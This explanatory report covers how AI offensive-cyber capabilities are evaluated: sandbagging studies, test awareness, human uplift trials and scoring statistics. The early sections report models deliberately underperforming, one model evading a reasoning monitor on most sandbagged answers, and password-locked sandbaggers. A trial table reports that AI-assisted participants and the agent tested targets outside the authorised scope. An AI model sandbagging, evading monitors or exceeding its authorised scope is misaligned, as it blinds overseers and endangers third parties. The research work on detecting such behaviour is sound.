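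OpenAI instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's sandbagged answers but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

Even with access to the full transcript, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on these questions, perhaps because a deliberately wrong choice looks just like a mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag covertly.

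*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the five performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might arouse suspicion.

The investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. Calling every model honest would have got three right. The task was hard partly because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a genuinely weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

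This was a hard test, with opponents who were trying to win, and it involved only one team of investigators. Models that decide for themselves to underperform might be easier to catch, because they might write down their plans, or harder to catch, because they might adapt to the investigation.

There is much less evidence of spontaneous sandbagging. Anthropic found none when it monitored Mythos 5.1 in internal use, but a model has less reason to look weak in everyday work than in a test of dangerous skills. Anthropic also found that the model was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

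None of these studies found a model holding back on an offensive-security task of its own accord. Some scores rule it out. For example, Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, so it can't have been hiding any skill that the benchmark measures. Deliberate underperformance is a greater concern when a model scores just below a danger threshold.

### Do models recognise tests?

A model has to recognise tests of dangerous skills to sandbag only on them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes scored above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models' internal activity therefore carries information about whether a prompt is a test, but the probes may still often confuse the two kinds.

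Models also mention tests in their reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. In simulated coding work at OpenAI, Astra's rate was 9.6%.

It is less clear that recognising a test changes what a model does. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but says it has seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that saying it is being tested has little effect on what a model does next. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

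A model will almost inevitably recognise a cyber test, since a request to recover a hidden flag shows that it is being tested. OpenAI found much more reasoning about grading and oversight on a modified set of very hard ExploitGym tasks than in simulated coding work. Astra's reasoning of this kind was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. A model that concludes that a task is impossible might give up early and lower its score without meaning to deceive. Recognising a test could also raise a score, if the model is more willing to attack a target it believes is fake.

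A model's remarks about its situation may not reveal what it believes, either. In one misconfigured cyber test, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was connected to the real internet. Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly behaved the same way until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had at first taken the model's statements at face value but later said it should have been more cautious.

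### Checks for full effort

One published check, *Propensities Please* (2026), gives a model the same 135 harmless data-analysis tasks with and without a note presenting them as a test of dangerous capabilities. Because only the note differs, a clear drop in the score with it suggests that the model is reacting to how the tasks are presented. But equal scores are weak evidence against deliberate underperformance if the model doesn't believe the note, or if it already suspects a test in both conditions.

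Researchers can also adjust a model's internal activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then used this method to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators often lack the access this requires, and a method that works on behaviour trained into a model on purpose may not work on behaviour that arose by itself.

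Further training worked best in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues. Training on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training on demonstrations from other tests didn't, nor did training against refusals. Even with this method and another 80 person-hours, the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly, because the training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, which may be enough for an evaluator who only needs to know what the model can do.

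Using demonstrations to bring out hidden skill would be harder for long cyber attacks. The demonstrations in the experiment came from a stronger model and covered questions with clear answers. The most capable model may have no stronger model to copy, so a person would have to write out an attack that takes an expert many hours. If the score still didn't rise, the model might lack the skill, or the demonstration might have failed to bring it out. Taylor and colleagues also warn that full performance may be easier to restore in models trained to underperform without a password than in models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

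## How much does a model add to what a person can do?

In most of the tests described so far, the model works alone. Many attackers would work with it, asking it questions, running its code and deciding what to try next. Uplift is how much more people achieve with a model than without it. A beginner may get a great deal of help from a model that explains the next step, even if it fails every task by itself. Experts gain little when the model solves tasks they could have solved anyway.

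The size of the uplift depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose that 10% of beginners can break into a test server with no help, 25% with a search engine, 35% with last year's model and 40% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points over no help, 15 over a search engine and 5 over last year's model. A government asking how far AI has changed the threat probably wants the comparison with a search engine. If attackers already have last year's model, a developer deciding whether to release the new one needs the comparison with last year's.

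Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used the term for the improvement from one model version to the next. Always using the latest model as the baseline can also hide a large change that builds up over a series of small steps. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* called this a "boiling frog" problem.

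### Points, ratios, time and partial progress

The simplest measure is the difference between the two success rates, but their ratio can give a very different impression. A rise from 2% to 6% triples the success rate but adds only 4 percentage points, while a rise from 40% to 60% multiplies it by 1.5 and adds 20. Estimating the number of extra break-ins requires the difference, or the ratio together with the baseline. Published results sometimes emphasise the ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which reviews trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists one with ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

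Time saved is harder to interpret, because only people who finish have a completion time. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable at the start, but the people who finish in each group may not be comparable. If the model enables slower people to finish, they raise their group's average time, and the model appears to save less time than it does.

Evaluators can also give credit for partial progress, such as the number of stages completed or the severity of the flaws found. This helps when hardly anyone completes the whole attack. However, ten minor flaws may be less useful to an attacker than one that gives access to the internal network.

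### How a trial works

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model helps beginners attack the invented firm's customer portal. They recruit people and use a skills test to sort them into beginners and more experienced participants. Within each skill level, they randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so the groups differ only by chance. Everyone gets an identical copy of the portal and the same number of hours.

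People in the group with the model need some training in using it. One of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little uplift at first but succeed after six months of learning to use AI. A trial without training would therefore be weak evidence of how much the model would help an attacker who has had those six months. Evaluators also need to keep the model version fixed. Another practitioner, working on a cybersecurity study, noticed that the same public model had begun to refuse more requests since the team started planning.

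Participants know whether they have the model, and expecting help may itself make them try harder. Evaluators can still hide who had the model from the people scoring the results by removing group names from the reports and, ideally, any passages that reveal the use of AI.

### Confounds in trials with people

Participants in the control group may use AI even though they are meant to work without it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants may use commercial models after hours. Suppose the true success rates are 30% without the model and 50% with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model and benefits as much as the group given it, the control rate rises to 35% and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15.

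Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about several remedies, including restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Evaluators can then exclude their data, but the people who cheated may have been the ones who were stuck. Removing them would leave a stronger control group and make the uplift look smaller than it is.

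Dropout causes a similar problem. If control participants leave out of frustration, analysing only those who stayed again compares the model group with unusually able or stubborn people. But counting everyone who left as a failure would include people who left for unrelated reasons, such as a meeting.

Some trials give each person a task without the model and then another with it. This keeps differences between people from affecting the comparison, but participants may do better on the second task because of what they learned on the first. Evaluators can deal with this by having a randomly chosen half of the participants start with the model.

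Volunteers may also lack an attacker's motivation. Someone who hopes for a ransom might work on a problem for weeks, while a volunteer might give up after an hour. This difference could lead a study to either overstate or understate how much a model helps attackers. A model that makes the work less tedious might help a bored volunteer more than a determined criminal, who would have continued anyway. But a volunteer may also give up before the model's help makes a difference.

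### Why "no significant uplift" is a weak result

In an invented trial with 30 people per group, 12 succeed with the model (40%) and 9 without it (30%). The difference is 10 points, and its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.122, or 12.2 points.

The approximate 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 12.2, or −14 to 34 points. Because the interval includes zero, the evaluators would report no statistically significant uplift, even though the data are also compatible with a model that roughly doubles the success rate.

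If the true rates were 40% and 30%, only about one trial of this size in eight would give a significant result. The evaluators would need about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, and about 600 per group at the 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants in total.

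A null result can be informative if the confidence interval is narrow. If 1,000 people in each group had succeeded at the same rate of 30%, the interval would be about 4 percentage points either way, and the evaluators could reasonably conclude that uplift on that task was small.

A very hard task can also hide uplift. If nobody in either group of 30 succeeds, the formula gives a difference of zero with an interval of zero width. The formula is useless here, because even if the model had raised the true success rate from zero to 5%, a group of 30 would still have no successes about one time in five.

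### Meta's trial in 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) tested whether Meta's Llama 3 405B helped people attack simulated computers. The participants were 62 Meta employees, half offensive-security experts and half with technical backgrounds but no security expertise. They spent an hour on one challenge with search engines but no language model, then an hour on another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 as a chatbot.

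Novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and took about 9 minutes less per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases. Neither change was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in either hour.

All participants used the model in the second hour, so the trial can't separate its help from what they had learned in the first. That learning would make the model look more helpful than it was. Wan and colleagues also list confounds that may have made it look less helpful. Some participants ran short of time in the second hour because of meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted observers to have the complete output.

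Wan and colleagues call the uplift negligible, a stronger claim than their data support. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the trial could detect only large effects. The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns a 2024 chatbot that couldn't run commands itself.

### The trials published in 2026

Few human trials of cyber uplift have appeared since then, and most uplift research concerns biology. Some of the evidence is very limited. For example, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compares one novice using an AI agent with 29 people who had entered the previous year's competition. However, two randomised trials provide useful numbers.

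AISI commissioned the larger study from RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 157 participants, some novices and some more technical, to work with or without AI. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, covering network operations, operating systems, and the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

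Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains reveal little about how much AI helps people complete an attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Most of the estimated effects on chain completion were not statistically significant, and neither were the time savings.

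The gap between 18 and 5 points is only weak evidence that novices gain more. If half the participants were novices, each group would have had about 39 of them, and the margin of error on their 18-point gain could be as large as 22 points either way. The margin on the gap between the two skill levels would be even larger.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. Refusals also reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI encountered a refusal, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured uplift from models with safeguards, and the same models may have helped more without them.

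The effect was much larger in the second trial. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the Claude Code scaffold, and the other could not use any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network in which only the outer part was directly accessible.

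Participants could report as many security findings as they liked. Yu and colleagues checked each one against the evidence, removed duplicates, and pooled the accepted findings into one catalogue. Two experts then rated the severity of each catalogued finding from 1 point for information alone to 8 points for complete control of a target, so the same finding earned the same points whoever reported it. The researchers also ran the agent once without a person.

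| Result | People without the model | People with the model | Agent alone, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Made a finding in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested targets outside the authorised scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the model had both a higher score and more findings, which would be very unlikely by chance. The share of people who reached the internal network was 50 percentage points higher with the model. Treating the two groups as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 24 to 76 percentage points, so even a small trial can detect an effect this large. But the highest individual score, 158, came from someone working without the model.

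Counting unchecked findings would have slightly overstated the uplift. The group with the model submitted 411 candidate findings and the other group submitted 139. The researchers rejected about a quarter of the first set and about a fifth of the second, though the second figure is a calculation from the published averages.

Several differences may explain why this trial found so much more uplift than RAND's. The model was newer and could act on its own, and Yu and colleagues chose one that would not frequently refuse authorised work. They also gave credit for partial progress. The participants had penetration testing experience, so the result may not apply to beginners. It also comes from only one network and one model.

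The control group worked without any language model, which is also unusual in this field. In a survey by the same researchers, 159 of 167 people with penetration-testing experience had used language models for such work in the previous year, so some of the control group may have been deprived of a familiar tool. The trial measures how much this model adds compared with using no language model. A comparison with the tools people already use would probably show less uplift.

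A hacking contest can supply far more participants, but it doesn't randomly assign them to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes an event with 958 human-only teams and 120 teams of AI agents under human oversight. According to Hack The Box, whose platform hosted the event, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.89 times the human-only teams' rate on medium-difficulty challenges and 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Teams chose whether to use AI, and those able to set up an agent may already have been more skilled, so these ratios don't measure uplift.

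### Estimating uplift without a trial

Nobody can recruit a government's best hackers for a trial, or test a model that doesn't exist yet. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, instead used expert estimates to build nine risk models, for scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model calculates

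expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the chances of completing each step, given success in the step before. Experts estimate how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, and give a range for each estimate. Software then draws many random values from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible harm.

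These models can represent efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks), and target uplift (the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims). A trial in which every participant attacks the same server for a day mainly measures efficacy uplift.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 human experts, and nine took part. The nine estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, then discussed their answers and estimated again. This one scenario took weeks or months of work, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity experts and asked it to answer as each of them. One human expert reviewed its answers for implausible values.

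For the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The risk model multiplies its factors, so if the simulated experts put each of the three quantities at half the human value, the estimated harm would be one eighth as large. In some comparisons, the human experts predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

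The simulated experts also made logical errors. They sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI that could solve a harder task, although the prompt specified that it could also solve all the easier ones. For espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, their estimates implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the expected harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' prediction that AI tools would cause friction for attackers, and partly to the way the estimates were made. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and so lowered the average.

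Nobody has data linking a benchmark score to the number or success of real attacks, so the estimates could be wrong even if they agreed with those of the human experts. Those experts' own estimates varied widely, and one was three times lower than the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked it. Errors in benchmark scores also carry over to the estimates, so a Cybench score inflated by shortcuts would inflate the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their models are more useful for showing which assumptions cause a disagreement.

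### When the agent does most of the work

The RAND trial was out of date before its results appeared. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the person supervising mostly dealt with processes that had stopped responding.

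In the earlier trial, people had up to eight hours and almost never completed the harder challenges, even with AI. The models had since changed, and people had moved from a chatbot that gives advice to an agent that acts, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed. It does show that a small uplift measured with a chatbot can be a very poor guide to what a beginner could do with an agent a few months later. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a real attacker who often gave agents only vague instructions and let them work out the rest.

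If an agent can complete an attack alone, its uplift for a beginner is roughly its own success rate minus the beginner's. Evaluators then learn little from a trial with beginners that they couldn't learn by testing the agent alone, except whether beginners can install it and give it a sensible goal. Evaluators need to include the model alone as a third condition to find out what the person still contributes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices with and without models, the models alone, and human experts on biology tasks.

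The trial by Yu and colleagues gives mixed evidence on what the person contributes. In its only run, the agent alone scored higher than the average person working with it. But it kept exploring one application in the outer network and never got further, whereas 13 of the 20 people with the model reached the internal network. One of them told the agent to leave that same application for another, which led to further progress. Yu and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, deeper attacks remain difficult without a person. One run is too little to establish this, because an agent that reached the internal network 65% of the time, as the people did, would still fail in about one run in three.

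People in that trial chose the goal and also intervened 1,131 times. After about a third of these interventions, the agent changed its line of attack or added a new one. Of the 60 survey respondents who mainly gave their tools a goal and let them plan the work, 46 still had to intervene at least sometimes.

As that need shrinks, the number of attacks per person may matter more than the success rate of each attack. Suppose an attacker makes two attempts a month, each with a 10% chance of success, and agents increase this to 40 attempts a month with the same chance. The expected number of break-ins rises from one every five months to four a month, but a trial that gives each participant one target would show no uplift.

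## How should attempts, costs and human times be turned into a score?

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the same results can produce very different scores. If it succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, an evaluator could report either a 30% success rate or a roughly 92% chance that at least one of five attempts would succeed.

### One attempt, the average, or at least one success

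The chance of success on a single attempt matters most for an attacker who gets only one try, for example because a failure would alert the defenders. Running each task once gives a rough estimate of this chance, and averaging several runs gives a better one. The average also predicts how many break-ins to expect from an attacker who tries many similar targets once each.

The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is a suitable score when the attacker can keep trying at no risk, such as when looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that attackers "need only succeed once". But on a live network, a failed attempt may lead the defenders to block the next one. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy with an exploit that opens a system but harder with a list of suspected flaws.

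If *c* of *n* attempts succeed, the standard estimate of the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no success. With 3 successes in 10 attempts and *k* = 5, that is 21 of 252 sets, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

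The more obvious calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 83%. Unlike the standard formula, it comes out too low when averaged over many repetitions of a test. But ten attempts are too few for either estimate to be precise. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate per attempt is about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of at least one success in five attempts anywhere from 29% to over 99%.

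Evaluators should apply the formula to each task separately and then average the results. An agent that has a 50% chance on every task will solve about 97% of them at least once in five attempts. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest also averages 50%, but extra attempts don't raise its score. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding that real agents are closer to the second case than one might expect. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, against about 60% predicted if the runs were independent.

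For an attacker who needs an agent to work every time, the relevant measure is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* test runs, the estimate is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). With 3 successes in 10 runs, the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed is about 7%.

Published results often mix these measures. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges (91%) at least once and averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench. Some of the difference may come from the counting rule rather than task difficulty.

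### Time and money per success

The expected time to a success, the counterpart of cost per success, is the average length of a successful run divided by the success rate. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) tested an agent with and without strategic guidance based on game theory. Guidance raised the success rate from 13.3% to 42.9%. Successful runs took longer with guidance (20.2 minutes, against 16.7), but the expected time to a success fell from 126 minutes to 47, and the cost per success fell from $2.71 to $0.12.

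The time calculation assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones. If failed attempts usually run until they hit a limit, the real time per success is longer.

The cost of an agent's best run can also be misleading. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The other runs took longer, so the average cost of a success was probably higher.

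### Twelve out of twelve

GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is the rate *p* at which *p*¹² = 0.025, or about 74%. A model with that success rate would solve Zero Energy in all 12 runs about once in every 40 such tests.

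This interval covers only further runs on the same range. Even a thousand runs on Zero Energy would reveal little about how often the model could break into other networks, because those networks might have different weaknesses.

The same problem affects larger test sets. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of 40 tasks and succeeds half the time. The 400 results are not independent, because an agent that solves a task once is more likely to solve it again. If *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts at the same task, the results carry about as much information as 400 / (1 + 9*ρ) independent observations.

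| Correlation between attempts at a task | Equivalent independent observations | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | ±5 points |
| 0.5 | 73 | ±11 points |
| 1 | 40 | ±15 points |

At a correlation of 0.5, making 100 attempts at each task instead of ten would raise the equivalent number only from 73 to 79. Doubling the number of tasks would raise it to 145.

UK AISI deals with this in its time-horizon estimates by resampling. It repeatedly draws random sets of tasks, then random runs of those tasks, and measures how much the result varies. It has also published HiBayES, a statistical framework for results with this layered structure, and optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. Neither can make up for gaps in the test set. If only two of the 40 tasks involve cryptography, the overall score may be fairly precise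 but supports almost no claim about the model's skill at cryptography.

Small leads on small sets of tasks are especially unreliable. Digital Today gives UK AISI's results on its hardest level of CTF tasks as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a gap of one success in every 35 attempts. Earlier the same month, AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by more than the gap between the two models, either because the tasks changed or by chance.

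### How a time horizon works

A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. A time horizon instead gives the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take human experts. METR developed the method for software tasks, and *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied it to hacking.

Evaluators start by timing human experts on each task or estimating how long they would take. They then run the model on all the tasks and plot its successes and failures against those human times, using a logarithmic scale for time. Next they fit a logistic curve, which Zhao writes as

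*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that the model solves a task that takes a human time *t*. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Finally, evaluators choose a success rate, usually 50% or 80%, and read the matching task length off the curve. For an invented model with *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 1, the curve gives these values:

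| Time a human expert needs | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

This model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If *β* were 0.7, success would fall more gradually, and the 80% horizon would be about 17 minutes for the same 50% horizon. Requiring repeated success also shortens the horizon. In one analysis that Zhao cites, the horizon at which METR's models had a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than their ordinary 50% horizon.

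*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, warns that a time horizon does not measure how long an agent can work unattended. The agent may be much faster than the human. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks, which could take a human expert about 12 hours.

A model may still fail some tasks shorter than its time horizon. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. In its later work on token budgets, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

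### How fast are cyber time horizons growing?

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024 and using its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Task length grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

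The February estimate relies on few models, but leaving out any one of them still gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks.

By mid-2026, AISI had estimated that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the strongest models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the 2-hour one. AISI's longest task in the spring was 12 hours, so unless it had since added longer ones, 14 hours is longer than any task the models attempted. The newer estimates also use a penalised logistic curve, which can give a finite horizon even when a model solves nearly every task, but that horizon may depend heavily on the penalty.

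Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, made a separate estimate in 2026. Peters says in a comment on *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that it grew out of his work on the method. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) lists the benchmarks Lyptus used, including Cybench, CVE-Bench and CyberGym. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the token limits Lyptus used.

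| | AISI, February 2026 | Lyptus Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human times | Experts timed on over a third of the tasks, estimates for the rest | Estimates for 291 tasks, calibrated by ten professionals |
| Success rate for the trend | 80% | 50% |
| Tokens per task | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Doubling time | 4.7 months since late 2024 | 5.7 months since 2024, 9.8 months since 2019 |

The two recent doubling times are fairly close, although AISI used its own tasks and Lyptus drew on public benchmarks. In both studies, the newest models were above the trend. Lyptus measured 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

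GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens. An unsigned summary, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, says Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. If so, some of the gain came from the second attempt rather than from the larger token budget.

The horizons themselves depend much more on the method. In mid-2025, Peters estimated a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models, doubling about every five months. The Lyptus estimate, for models released about ten months later, is about 30 times longer. At one doubling every 5.7 months, a six-minute horizon would have grown to only about 20 minutes in that time, so most of the increase probably came from changes in measurement.

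In the first study, each model had one attempt per task and at most 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTFs. Peters, a software engineer, estimated most of the human times with help from AI. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) then planned three to five runs per task, a paid security expert to estimate human times, and tasks based on real vulnerabilities as well as CTFs.

### Too few long tasks

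A strong model's horizon depends mostly on the longest tasks, and tests contain few of them. AISI had only six that take a human eight hours or more. Even with the 2.5-million-token cap, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. When a model hardly ever fails, the results give almost no information about where its success rate starts to fall, so AISI's upper limits for these two models were very high.

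METR's software tests have the same problem. Its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule and leaves models with 50% horizons above 16 hours out of the trend. This avoids fitting a line to unreliable numbers, but it also removes the models that would best show whether progress has sped up.

### Whose time is it?

If evaluators overestimated every human time by a factor of two, all the horizons would double but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length are worse because they can also distort the doubling time. Only the newest models solve many of the longest tasks, so overestimating the human times for those tasks would make recent progress look too fast. AISI has only a few human baselines for its six longest tasks.

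Experts' results also vary greatly. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), each professional found between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities in the same environment, and the time they spent actively working did not correlate with their success. A baseline from only one or two people could therefore be far from typical.

Competitions provide many more human times, but Cybench's first-solve times, for example, record only the fastest team. A commenter on Peters's first study objected that this isn't how long a typical expert would take. Peters agreed that this could help explain why his horizons were so short, since he had used the Cybench times to estimate times for other CTF tasks. If a typical expert needs four times as long as the fastest team, a model with a one-hour horizon based on first-solve times would have a four-hour horizon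 in typical expert time.

Competition times can also be too long, because a team may have spent hours on other puzzles before starting the one it solved. *AIRTBench* (2025), a set of challenges about attacking AI systems, reports average human solve times from under an hour to more than 2,000 hours, which is about a year of full-time work. The average was 41.6 hours for one fairly easy challenge that 82% of people solved. People probably didn't work on it continuously for that long, so the figures may include a lot of time away from the task.

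In recent competitions, many human competitors also used AI. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes teams at DiceCTF 2026 that were the first to solve several medium-difficulty challenges and openly credited their AI agents. At other recent events, AI-assisted teams solved cryptography challenges faster than people plausibly could. One team reportedly spent about $8,000 on model credits at a competition in October 2025.

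Using competition times from AI-assisted teams as human baselines would make models look worse. If a puzzle would take a good human team two hours but an AI-assisted team solves it in ten minutes, the evaluator records it as a ten-minute task. As AI improves, the recorded times get shorter, which hides some of the improvement. This is a particular problem for evaluators who choose recent tasks to avoid contamination, because competition times for recent tasks are the least likely to come from people working without AI. These evaluators would need to pay experts to solve new tasks without AI, which is expensive for tasks that take a day or more.

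### When everyone scores nearly 100%, or zero

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it. Its score then can't show which of them is better, or how much better the next model is. A test can saturate at one level of difficulty before another. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 99% on AISI's practitioner tasks but 71.4% on its expert tasks. Averaging the levels can hide a real difference between models. If two models solve every task in the easier three-quarters of a test but differ by 20 points on the rest, their overall scores differ by only 5 points.

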